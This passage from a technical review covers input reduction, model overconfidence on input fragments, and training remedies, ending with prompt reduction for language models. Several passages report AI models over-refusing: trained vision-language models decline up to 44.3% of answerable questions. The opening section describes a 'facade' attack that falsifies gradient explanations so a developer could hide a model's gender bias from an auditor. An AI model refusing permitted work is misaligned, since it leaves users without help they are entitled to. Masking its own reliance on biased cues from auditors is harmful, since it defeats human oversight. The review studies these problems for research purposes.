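| Task | Stop words among remaining words, original | Combined | Reductions with only stop words, original | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21.7% | 61.5% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
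| SNLI | 16.0% | 63.1% | 2.7% | 33.9% |
| SQuAD | 24.2% | 28.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

On the first two tasks, most of the remaining words were now stop words. On SQuAD, the attack had little effect on input reduction and lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 77.0% to 73.4%.

Wang and colleagues say the altered reductions wrongly imply that stop words matter most to the model. But the search still ran the combined model after each deletion, so the remaining stop words really were enough for it to keep its answer. They would probably have been enough for the original model in most cases too, since the facade barely affects the answers. A sentiment model has to choose "positive" or "negative" even for a text without any opinion, and its default will often match its answer to the full review. The attack thus steers the search towards one sufficient set of words and away from others that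 would reveal more.

A facade could help a developer hide a bias from an auditor. Wang and colleagues trained a model to tell whether a biography described a surgeon or a physician, on data from which they had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians. Words such as "he" and "her" had gradient scores 15% above average. After they added the facade, the scores were 56% below average. An auditor who used these scores to reduce a biography would tend to delete the pronouns early, even if the model still relied on them.

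Leave-one-out doesn't use gradients, so this attack shouldn't affect it. Integrated gradients resisted the attack better than plain gradients did. Most researchers test models that nobody has tampered with, but the attack shows that gradients can differ greatly from the real effects of deletion. For short texts, it takes little effort to compute the exact effects of some deletions and compare them with the gradient estimates.

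### Controls to run

Random subsets are the easiest control, so they should come first. They need the same number of features and the same filling as the selected ones, and several random draws show how much the results vary. But evenly scattered pixels are an imperfect match for pixels that cluster. A researcher can fix this by applying the mask selected for one photograph to another with a different label. If a retrained network names the object in the second photograph, it is using the pixel values, but if it gives the first photograph's label, it is relying on the mask. Training a network on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would show how much the positions reveal about the label.

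To measure the power of the search, one can run it for the predicted label and for several random ones, with the same threshold and batch size, and compare the sizes of the subsets. Random labels can also be used to measure leakage. One can draw a random label for every training and test photograph, select pixels that support it, and train a new network to predict the label from those pixels. A photograph contains no evidence about a random label, so with ten labels, any accuracy reliably above 10% must come from the selection. If accuracy approached 95%, the retraining result on CIFAR-10 would not be evidence of a pattern in the data.

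The other models used to test the reduced inputs should include one with the same architecture but different starting weights, and one trained on randomly masked inputs. The networks that Carter and colleagues trained on random 5% subsets of pixels would suit the second role well, since their training images were missing just as many pixels. If these networks were much more accurate on selected subsets than on random ones, the selected pixels would probably contain useful evidence, because networks trained on random subsets could not have learned to infer the class from which pixels were selected.

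Testing a finished subset with other replacement values is a separate check from repeating the whole search with those values. If the input contains several sufficient subsets, the original subset can stay sufficient with the new values even though a new search picks other features. If the original subset stops being sufficient, the original replacement values helped keep the model confident.

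## Why confidence stays high, and training that changes it

An ordinary classifier learns to give a high probability to the correct label for each whole question or photograph in its training data. Its response to the word "did" alone, or to 24 scattered pixels, is an unplanned by-product of that training.

### What training leaves open

Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of −log f(y | x) over the training examples, where y is the correct label. This loss, called cross-entropy, is 0.69 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 when it gives 0.99. It never reaches zero, so the network can always lower it a little by becoming more confident. The average doesn't include fragments, so two networks with the same loss could respond to a fragment in opposite ways.

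The last step of the network, the softmax, turns a score z_k for each label k into a probability:

f(k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

A softmax turns the network's scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the scores. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the network can't lower all of them at once. Suppose a network with ten labels looks at a photograph of a ship and computes a score of 20 for "ship" and 5 for every other label. Hiding most of the pixels lowers these scores to 10 and 0. The score for "ship" has halved, but its probability falls only from 0.999997 to 0.9996. The network could express doubt by giving each of the ten labels a probability of 0.1, but training on complete examples doesn't teach it to do this for fragments.

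Networks often start with high confidence, so it can fall a lot. *ADS-C* (2026), a study of how to stop people from copying a classifier by querying it, reports how much probability is typically left for all other labels combined. The last two columns of the table are derived from that figure. A confidence of 0.99 corresponds to log-odds of 4.6.

| Dataset | Median probability of all other labels | Log-odds of the answer | Share of log-odds the network can lose and stay at 0.99 |
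|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0000008 | 14.0 | 67% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.0004 | 7.8 | 41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.006 | 5.1 | 10% |

Carter and colleagues tested different networks, but the first row suggests that a threshold of 0.99 is much less strict on CIFAR-10 than it sounds. On a typical photograph, the evidence, measured in log-odds, could fall by two thirds before confidence dropped below 0.99.

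Training doesn't constrain the model's confidence on fragments, so it can be low as well as high. The search finds fragments with high confidence because it tries many and keeps those on which confidence stays high. In the same way, it can find pixels that the model confidently assigns to a randomly chosen label.

Feng and colleagues attribute their results to overconfidence. They compare reduced inputs to "rubbish examples", Goodfellow and colleagues' term for inputs such as pure noise, which a person would assign to no class but a network may label confidently. Overtraining could make the problem worse, but questions could be shortened just as far with versions of DrQA from early in training as with later ones. One would expect this if the cause is that the loss doesn't include fragments, since they are missing throughout training.

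Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a formal version of this argument for models that answer questions about images. The best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best possible model. The difference is exactly I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the answers can largely be predicted from the questions, this difference is small, and training hardly favours a model that uses the image. For 46% of the questions across the ten kinds of data they used, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image.

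They also suggest that when the image is missing, a model may answer as if it had seen the image that usually accompanies such a question. The same idea could explain the Tesla example. People would probably ask only a few questions about the paragraph, and a model that assumes the most likely one would mark "Colorado Springs experiments" whether the question was complete or only "did". That models fill in missing input this way is an assumption, which the proof about the loss does not establish.

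One of their experiments tests the role of complete examples more directly by further training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, on questions that all came with the right image. Before this training, the model answered as if a blank or wrong image showed what the question was about in 44.7% of cases. Afterwards it did so in 96.4%. Some of the increase may reflect a change of style, because instructing the original model to answer directly also raised the rate, to 89.9%. Either way, the extra training on complete examples did not make the model better at detecting missing evidence.

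### What calibration leaves out

A calibrated classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the test inputs into groups by confidence and averages the difference between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each group by its size. The test inputs are all complete, so a network can score perfectly and still have any level of confidence on a fragment of an input.

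Applying the same measure to reduced inputs would not solve the problem. A search that keeps the model's answer also keeps its accuracy, so if confidence hardly changes, the difference between the two hardly changes either. This happened with ResNet18 and its 5% pixel subsets, so by this measure its confidence on scattered pixels looks almost as justified as its confidence on photographs. The measure does not account for the need to run the network on the whole photograph to find those pixels.

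*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) shows that a model can be calibrated even though its confidence doesn't track the evidence, and that this can happen even when the test includes incomplete inputs. Suppose every question comes in two versions, one with all the evidence and one without the key fact. A model is right 90% of the time on the first and 10% of the time on the second. If it reports a confidence of 0.5 for both, it is perfectly calibrated, since it is right half the time overall.

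Let c be the model's confidence and p its true chance of being right. Li and colleagues prove that the average of (c − p)² equals the squared error in each question's average confidence plus the variance of c − p among versions of the same question. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.4² = 0.16. Calibration does not limit the second term, which shrinks only if confidence rises and falls with the evidence.

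### Rescaling the confidence

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for an overconfident network. It divides every score z_k by one number T before the softmax, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on a set of labelled examples. In their study of overinterpretation, Carter and colleagues fitted T on half of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, measured the calibration error on the other half, and then searched for sufficient subsets again with a threshold of 0.99.

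| Network | Calibration error | Mean subset, share of pixels | Photographs with confidence of at least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 3.91% → 0.91% | 2.36% → 2.94% | 7,829 → 5,805 |
| ResNet18 | 2.49% → 1.00% | 2.53% → 3.54% | 8,596 → 5,934 |
| VGG16 | 4.95% → 1.56% | 2.18% → 8.26% | 9,048 → 23 |

For ResNet18, the average subset grew from about 26 pixels to 36. Carter and colleagues judge the new subsets to be as meaningless as the old ones. The increase was larger for VGG16, but its new average is based on only 23 of 10,000 photographs.

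The small effect is easier to understand with two labels, where dividing the scores by T also divides the log-odds by T. With T = 2, a rescaled confidence of 0.99 corresponds to an original confidence of about 0.9999, so searching the rescaled network is the same as searching the original one with a stricter threshold. With ten labels this equivalence is approximate, but rescaling still gives the network no new way to distinguish a photograph from a fragment.

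The averages before and after also cover different photographs, because the second average excludes those that fell below 0.99. The remaining photographs were the network's most confident cases, which probably need fewer pixels to reach a given threshold, so the subset for any one photograph may have grown by more than the table shows.

Temperature scaling offers even less protection against the word search of Feng and colleagues, which requires only that the answer stay the same. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes which label has the highest score, so any reduced text that passed before will still pass.

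Corrections fitted to masked inputs are more likely to work. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* addresses a related problem, a systematic shift in a model's outputs when features are hidden. Its correction, MCal, reduced this shift more than temperature scaling did, without lowering accuracy.

### Smaller subsets for wrong answers

Carter and colleagues found that misclassified photographs had smaller sufficient subsets on average than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified ones. This held for all three CIFAR-10 networks at every threshold, and also on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with added noise, blur and other damage. The result is surprising because less confident predictions would be expected to need more pixels. A prediction that starts at 0.992 can lose less confidence before dropping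 below 0.99 than one that starts at 0.99999.

Lower confidence can't explain this, since it should have made the subsets larger. Carter and colleagues conclude that relying on a few pixels may be causing errors on real images. A few pixels might resemble another class so strongly that they outweigh the rest of the picture. The search would hide the rest first, because those pixels are evidence against the model's answer, and end with a very small set.

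The mix of predicted classes might also help explain why misclassified photographs have smaller subsets. Subset size differs considerably between predicted classes, so if networks make most of their mistakes when predicting classes with small subsets, misclassified photographs will have smaller subsets on average. Comparing right and wrong answers within each predicted class would settle this. Kelly and colleagues found larger sets for misclassified images when they used ReX, so subset size is not yet a reliable sign of an error.

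### Training for uncertainty on reduced inputs

If the trouble is that fragments are missing from training, the obvious remedy is to add them. Feng and colleagues did this with entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability:

H(f) = −Σ_k f(k) log f(k).

With three labels, the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11. The maximum is 1.10, when each label has a probability of one third.

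They ran input reduction on every training example and collected all the shortest versions that beam search found. Then they continued training the finished model to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃)).

The first sum rewards confidence in the right label on ordinary examples x, and the second rewards uncertainty on reduced examples x̃. λ sets the balance between them and was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. Training alternated two batches of ordinary examples with two batches of reduced ones, and each sum had its own Adam optimizer. Adam adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradient, so it largely cancels a constant factor such as λ. The learning rate and the number of updates probably mattered more than λ.

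The table compares results before and after this training. The SNLI figures in the last two columns are averages over the three labels.

| Task | Model accuracy, full text | Words left after reduction | Human score, reduced text | Preferred to random reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.72 → 51.61 | 53.7% → 62.8% |
| SNLI | 85.71 → 85.72 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 47.0 → 48.9 | 47.6% → 55.5% |
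| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.60 → 51.85 | 61.6% → 61.9% |

After this training, accuracy on full inputs stayed about the same, and the search could no longer shorten the texts as far. It now reduced the Tesla question to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did", with a confidence of 0.52 instead of 0.91. It reduced the football question to "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game" instead of "Who the defeat the". It reduced the SNLI example about two dancers to "two man dancing" instead of "dancing", keeping the words that contradict the premise.

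The evidence that people benefited is strong for SQuAD and weak for SNLI. Human F1 on the reduced SQuAD questions rose by 20 points. Some of this gain must come from length, since the reduced questions were more than twice as long as before, but people also came to prefer them to random reductions of the same length. On SNLI, accuracy rose by only two points, which could be chance, and it fell slightly for neutral pairs. On VQA, people answered more questions correctly but preferred the reduced questions to random reductions no more often than before.

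Feng and colleagues also trained models on examples shortened at random to the same lengths. This neither improved accuracy nor made the reduced texts longer. The model therefore has to learn from the fragments on which it is overconfident, not just any short inputs, much as adversarial training uses the alterations that fool a network.

Maximum entropy is a crude target, however. The premise about a man in a black shirt and the single word "blue" give good reason to favour "contradiction", but the objective rewards a model for giving each label a probability of one third. Feng and colleagues note that SNLI hypotheses contain clues to the label even without the premise. A better target would be the share of each label among inputs that contain the same words.

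Longpre and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to BERT and XLNet. They mixed reduced and ordinary questions in equal numbers from the start of training on SQuAD, instead of correcting an already trained model. The penalty improved neither generalization nor resistance to adversarial examples. Together with the steady accuracies in the table, this suggests that a model can learn to be less confident on reduced questions without handling full questions any differently.

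The idea is still used for images. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) generates inputs that lie outside the training data and uses them for half of every training batch. The network learns to give all labels equal probability on these inputs, which is also what maximum-entropy training encourages.

### Ensembles and input dropout

Carter and colleagues tried two remedies that don't require reduced examples. The first was an ensemble, a group of networks whose scores are averaged. Their ensemble of five ResNet18 networks with different starting weights reached 96.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.00% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 95.17% and 75.08% for a single network. The ensemble's sufficient subsets were also larger than those of its members.

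A subset of pixels that makes one network confident rarely does the same for another, so with an ensemble the search has to keep more pixels until several networks agree. Suppose some pixels give the right label a logit lead of 10 over each of the other nine labels in one network, while the other four networks score all ten labels equally. The first network alone is 99.96% confident. Across the ensemble, the average lead is 2 and confidence is only 45%.

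The second remedy was input dropout, which gave each pixel a 20% chance of being replaced by zero during both training and testing.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% → 91.02% | 69.44% → 75.46% | 83.98% → 81.88% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% → 94.15% | 75.08% → 80.35% | 88.89% → 86.28% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% → 91.09% | 74.14% → 80.43% | 86.23% → 81.00% |

Accuracy rose by five to six points on damaged photographs but fell by one to three points on the ordinary test set. The sufficient subsets also grew. Carter and colleagues suggest that random gaps in the input disrupt the spurious signals that lead to overinterpretation, and they recommend ensembles or input dropout for high-stakes uses.

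The CIFAR-10.1 results in the last column make this explanation less convincing. CIFAR-10.1 consists of 2,000 new photographs that other researchers collected in much the same way as the originals. If dropout had moved the networks from accidental patterns to more meaningful ones, one might expect it to help on these photographs too, but accuracy fell by two to five points. Part of the gain on CIFAR-10-C may come from the fact that missing pixels resemble noise.

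Dropout also doesn't train the network to be less confident when most of an image is missing. It hides about 205 of the 1,024 pixels, so the network practically never trains on an image with 95% of its pixels missing, and the target is always the correct label with full confidence. The larger subsets probably arise because a network that may lose any pixel learns to rely on many of them.

### Whether a larger subset makes more sense

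Carter and colleagues treat larger subsets as a sign of less overinterpretation because accuracy in their human test correlated strongly with the share of pixels shown (R² = 0.94).

That test compared smaller and larger parts of the same photographs, and people recognize more when they see more of a picture. It therefore doesn't show that a network with larger sufficient subsets relies on more meaningful pixels. The differences are also tiny. In the human test, each additional percentage point of pixels raised accuracy by roughly one point. If the same rate applied to very small subsets, the growth from 2.53% to 3.54% after temperature scaling would let people name about one more photograph in a hundred.

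A subset can grow for reasons unrelated to meaning. Raising the threshold or averaging the scores of several networks enlarges it. In the examples Carter and colleagues show, the ensemble's subset draws on its members' subsets. Combining five meaningless scatters of pixels produces a larger scatter, and nobody tested whether people can make sense of it. A very small subset can also be meaningful, as the word "superb" is in a film review.

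*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) takes almost the opposite view of what a good model needs, arguing that accurate image models may learn too few sufficient cues. A network should be able to recognize a swan from its head, neck or wings alone, so that losing one does no harm. The method finds regions whose removal pushes the network towards a competing class, and uses them to build altered training images. A network that learned to do this well would have several small sufficient subsets, and a measure based on subset size would penalize it for them.

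Subset size is therefore most useful for comparing searches on the same network with the same threshold. To test whether a remedy makes the subsets more sensible, researchers should compare how accurately people classify subsets of equal size from the network before and after the remedy.

### Training a network to rely on the object

Chefer and colleagues tried to change which parts of a photograph a vision transformer uses. They computed a relevance map R, which combines the network's attention with gradients to score each part of the image from 0 to 1. A mask S marks the object. Their training loss adds three terms:

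- The background term is the mean square of R outside the object, which pushes relevance there towards 0.
- The foreground term is the mean square of R − 1 inside the object, which pushes relevance there towards 1.
- The classification term is the cross-entropy for the label the network already predicts, which keeps the network from losing its ability to classify.

The background term has nearly seven times the weight of the foreground term. The training used only 1,500 photographs, three from each of 500 classes. For ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 80.3% on ImageNet but rose from 35.1% to 42.2% on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. On such new datasets, accuracy improved about as much for classes absent from the 1,500 photographs as for those included.

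Carter and colleagues objected that such methods need people to mark the right pixels. Chefer and colleagues got similar results with automatically generated masks, reaching 40.8% on ObjectNet, so the need for human marking is no longer a serious obstacle.

The gains on ObjectNet are good evidence that the training changed the network's behaviour as well as its heatmaps. They are weaker evidence that background was the main problem, because ViT-B trained without the background term still achieved about two thirds of the gain, reaching 39.7% on ObjectNet, and lost no accuracy on ImageNet.

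The method also does nothing to lower confidence on fragments, and its classification term even rewards the network for becoming more confident in whatever it already predicts. A network could learn to use the swan instead of the lake and still be 99% confident when only a few pixels of the swan are left.

### Training models to decline

Unlike a classifier with fixed labels, a model that writes its answer can say that it doesn't know, but current models do so unevenly. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) removed the images from 1,300 questions about them, and three vision-language models never refused to answer. A fourth, Gemma-4-31B, refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 that asked it to count objects. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) withheld clinical information from language models and offered "insufficient information" as an answer. Even the models that abstained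 most did so in fewer than 40% of cases, and many of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

Ahmed and colleagues trained vision-language models to decline to answer when the image is blank or wrong. Their method, TIDE, first trains the part that connects images to the language model, so that it matches each question with its own image. It then trains the model on every question four times: with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind, and a wrong image of another kind. The model is trained to answer correctly when it has the right image and to refuse in the other three cases.

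To find out which examples matter, they ran only the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different training data. The table shows how often the model answered as if a blank or wrong image supported the question, and how often it failed to answer when the image was right.

| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same kind | Wrong, other kind | Right image, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
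| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| All four | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| All four, wrong images chosen at random | 0% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 24.0% |
| Right images with some unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

Some of what the model learned carried over to kinds of input it had not trained on. In two further runs without blank images, training on wrong images of the same kind cut the rate on wrong images of another kind to 5.0%, and training on both kinds cut the rate on blank images to 21.8%. But training on blank images left the rates on wrong images above 90%, and training to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image did little to help the model detect a wrong or missing one. These results support the main idea behind entropy fine-tuning, that training has to include inputs the model should be unsure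 about.

The results of Ahmed and colleagues differ from those of Feng and colleagues in one respect. Training on random wrong images worked as well as training on carefully chosen ones, while training on randomly shortened questions did not work at all. This is probably because the models were tested differently. Ahmed and colleagues used wrong images that nobody had selected for their effect on the model. Feng and colleagues used a search for the model's weakest points, and training on random examples may not protect against that.

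Training with both stages of TIDE lowered the overall rate of unsupported answers in all 15 runs, which covered ten models. The rates ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% after. Another AI model judged the answers, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it counted too many as unsupported, both before and after training. Training also left the models prone to refusing answerable questions. The model from the run with the lowest rate, 2.9%, failed to answer 44.3% of the questions that came with the right image.

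The first stage most closely resembles relevance training, because it strengthens the link between question and image without teaching the model when to decline. Used alone, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of unsupported answers from 45.0% to 72.6%, so making a model more sensitive to the right evidence evidently does not teach it to notice when that evidence is absent.

Wrong and blank images are extreme cases, and a reduced input usually keeps something relevant. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) comes closer to reduced inputs by training on questions about details that are too small to make out, hidden behind something or cut off at the edge. Ahmed and colleagues also found that a model trained only on the second stage declined to answer more often as they blurred the correct image, from 22.2% of the time to 74.8%. Its training included no blurred images, so some of the training's effect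 does carry over to partial evidence.

Li and colleagues trained a model directly on partial evidence. For each question they prepared several versions with different pieces of evidence, had the model answer each version ten times, and recorded the share of right answers. They then asked the model to choose between answering and seeking more information. They took the probability it gave to answering as its confidence, and their method, SuffiCE, trained this probability to match the recorded share. The target is therefore the model's chance of success with the evidence it has, rather than a flat distribution or a refusal.

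Some of their questions take three steps, each with its own paragraph of evidence, and the last paragraph contains the answer. When the original model saw only the first two paragraphs, it was right 6% of the time, but its confidence was 0.71. After training, confidence was 0.16. In a medical case, the model made the right diagnosis from a newborn's history alone in two of ten attempts, and confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.50, which is still far too high. Once the model also had the X-ray and the decisive biopsy, it was always right, with a confidence of 0.97.

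Platt scaling, which like temperature scaling only rescales the confidence, halved the average squared error of Qwen3.5-9B on medical examination questions, from 0.268 to 0.134. It couldn't change which answers the model was surer of. SuffiCE achieved a lower error, 0.107. Training the same model only on versions with complete evidence gave worse results than SuffiCE on every measure and dataset.

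The recent work therefore supports training on incomplete inputs over rescaling, and it offers better targets than maximum entropy. It has little bearing on ensembles or input dropout. In both studies, researchers prepared the incomplete inputs in advance, so the results don't show how the trained models would respond to fragments that a search picked to keep confidence high. Running input reduction on such a model would test this, and any fragments that still produced confident answers could go into the next round of training.

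## Reducing prompts for language and vision-language models

Input reduction needs some changes to work on a model that writes its answers, because such a model has no fixed list of labels. The model produces one token at a time, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes each step as a classification over the model's whole vocabulary. A 20-token answer is therefore the result of 20 classifications in a row, each of which takes the earlier tokens as part of its input.

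### Fixing a reference answer

If the model wrote a new answer after every deletion, the wording would keep changing and there would be no single probability to follow. The researcher therefore runs the model once on the full prompt x, saves its answer y = (y₁, …, yₙ), and from then on measures the probability of that same text. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the sum

log P(y | x) = Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

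as the quantity to trace back to the tokens of the prompt. A single forward pass over the prompt and the saved answer gives every term of the sum, and a backward pass gives the gradient for every prompt token. The estimated removal score is again the dot product of a token's embedding and its gradient. As with log-odds, taking the logarithm doesn't change the ranking.

The search should delete only the user's own words. Chat models receive each message between special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends, often after a system prompt with general instructions. If the search deleted these tokens, the input would no longer be in the model's usual question-and-answer format, and that alone could change the answer.

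Deletions can also change how the remaining text splits into tokens, because two word fragments may merge once the text between them is gone. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) retokenized the shortened text after each deletion so that the result would still work as ordinary text.

With these changes, a reduction has five steps.

1. Run the model on the full prompt, with random sampling turned off, and save its answer.
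2. Compute the gradient of log P(y | x) and score each token of the user's text.
3. Delete the lowest-scoring tokens and compute log P(y | x) for the shortened prompt.
4. Let the model answer the shortened prompt freely, and compare the new answer with the saved one.
5. Continue as long as the answers have the same meaning and the probability stays above a chosen threshold.

Step 4 is necessary because another answer can become more likely than the saved answer even while the saved answer's probability stays fairly high. The model might also output a request for the user to finish the question, and we could not detect this from the saved answer's probability alone.

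### Three measures of confidence

| Measure | How to obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Read the probability of the token that names the chosen option | Needs short answers from a fixed list |
| Whole-sequence probability | Multiply the probabilities of all the answer's tokens | Depends on length and wording |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a score, such as 0 to 10 | May not follow the model's own probabilities |

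Answer-token probability is the closest measure to a classifier's confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) added "So, the answer is" after a model's reasoning, read the probability of each option, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. This rescaling can hide uncertainty when the prompt is a fragment. If option A has a probability of 0.09 and the other options have 0.01 between them, the rescaled confidence in A is 0.90, although the model would most likely have written something other than one of the options.

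Whole-sequence probability works for longer answers. Suppose a saved answer has 20 tokens, and the first settles the answer. On the full prompt, the model gives the first token a probability of 0.90 and each of the others 0.99, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.74. Deleting part of the prompt then lowers the first token's probability to 0.30 but leaves the others unchanged, because they follow from the first. The whole answer's probability drops to 0.25. The geometric mean per token, a common correction for length, falls only from 0.985 to 0.933, so a threshold of 0.9 on that measure would miss the change.

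The same answer can also be worded in several ways. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". A deletion that makes the model switch from one to the other lowers the probability of the saved text without changing the advice. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and measuring how widely the probability spreads over the groups.

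Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested whether stated confidence follows these internal measures in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed options, they compared the model's stated confidence, scored from 0 to 10, with the probability of its chosen option. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135. On two tasks with free answers, they used semantic entropy as the internal measure, and the agreement varied with the task and the model.

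Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, had an average correlation of 0.172, compared with 0.118 for the base models, though that difference could be due to chance. Their calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was also higher, at 0.287 compared with 0.191. The correlations were weak partly because the scores often bunched near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to tell questions apart by their scores.

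Stated confidence is therefore a poor substitute for probability in input reduction. A model that reports 9 out of 10 for nearly every question may also report it for a fragment of one. Zhang and colleagues also found that praise or criticism before the question could raise the stated score without bringing it closer to the internal probability, so a search might change the score by deleting such a remark. However, they used complete questions, and the correlation between stated confidence and internal probability might be higher when some prompts are obviously incomplete.

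Internal confidence can also change while the answer stays the same. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, altered images slightly so that four vision-language models gave identical answers but often had higher confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. A search that checks only the answer would miss this change, so the researcher should record both the answer and the confidence at every step.

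If a model reasons in writing before it answers and the saved text includes that reasoning, the final answer follows almost entirely from the reasoning, and the answer's probability may stay near 1 even after the whole question has been deleted. Ozaki and colleagues also found that phrases such as "options hmm" in the reasoning were associated with higher confidence, although a reader would take them as signs of doubt. The researcher can have the model write new reasoning after each deletion, or can score the reasoning and the answer together.

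*Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (Singh and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) compares two such scores, one for the answer alone and one for the reasoning and answer together. Its method is a form of backward selection, like the 2018 word search, but it shortens the model's reasoning instead of the prompt.

On school arithmetic problems, reduction kept equations and symbols longest and removed pronouns and other references early. This pattern was weaker when only the answer's probability counted. The result makes more sense than the reduced input "did", but the model still had the complete question, and a model given the numbers in a problem may need little else.

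### The cost of a 300-token prompt

Singh and Hakkani-Tür computed exact scores, which takes a lot of compute for a long text. Removing all the tokens of a 300-token prompt one at a time this way takes 300 + 299 + … + 1 = 45,150 forward passes. A gradient search that deletes 10 tokens per step takes 30 gradient evaluations. Even if each evaluation takes as much compute as four forward passes, the exact search takes about 376 times as much compute as the gradient search.

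A mixed search would still save most of the computation. It could use 27 gradient evaluations to cut the prompt to 30 tokens, then order those by exact leave-one-out in 465 forward passes. Exact scores matter most at the end, when few words are left and the model may depend heavily on each. *DiffuMask* (Zheng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also sought to avoid removing tokens one by one, by training a separate model to mark many for deletion at once. It shortened prompts by up to 80%.

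Computing gradients requires the model's weights, which a company may not provide. If its service reports the probability of a chosen answer, a researcher can still compute exact leave-one-out scores. If it returns only text, the researcher has to estimate the probability by sampling. Estimating a probability of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.01 takes 900 sampled answers, because √(0.9 · 0.1/900) = 0.01. Scoring each of 300 tokens once at that precision would take 270,000 answers.

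Rauba and colleagues use smaller samples and a statistical test. They replace a token with one of similar meaning, sample answers to both versions of the prompt, and check whether the two sets of answers differ in meaning more than repeated answers to the same prompt do. This measures sensitivity to a substitution, so it doesn't show whether the model can do without the token. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead trains a second model to imitate how a closed model's answers depend on its prompts, and uses the second model's gradients to learn which prompt sentences matter. Any subset of sentences chosen this way still needs a test on the original model.

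Delta debugging needs only a rule for deciding whether two outputs match, so it works without gradients or probabilities. Alfageeh and colleagues used it on worked examples that teach a model to translate programming requests into logical formulas. They accepted a deletion only if the model still produced the expected formulas for two test inputs, and did so again on a repeated run.

Reduction removed from 38.4% of characters for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. Labels and logical expressions tended to survive, while ordinary prose disappeared. What remains is terse but sensible, because it shows the required format. The share removed was generally higher for larger models, but the study had only six models, and the share was lower for Mistral-Small-24B than for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Differences between model families could therefore explain much of the pattern.

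### Shorter prompts with similar output

*Prompt Minimization* addresses a different question from input reduction, though it looks like a modern version of it. Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had language models write 60 prompts, averaging 128 words, on subjects from mathematics to personal relationships. They then looked for much shorter prompts that lead to similar output. One method has a model condense the prompt, another keeps a pool of good candidates and has a model vary them, and the third uses reinforcement learning to train a model to compress prompts.

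The compression score in the table is the length of the new prompt divided by that of the original, so a lower score means a shorter prompt. The similarity score compares the outputs using BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, compression | Similarity | Qwen2.5 32B, compression | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct condensing | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
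| Pool of candidates | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.89 |

At a score of 0.04, a prompt of average length would shrink to about five words. These words don't have to come from the original prompt, because the methods rewrite it as readable text and can replace a long phrase with a short one. Juston and colleagues measured output similarity rather than confidence, so their results don't replicate the 2018 experiments.

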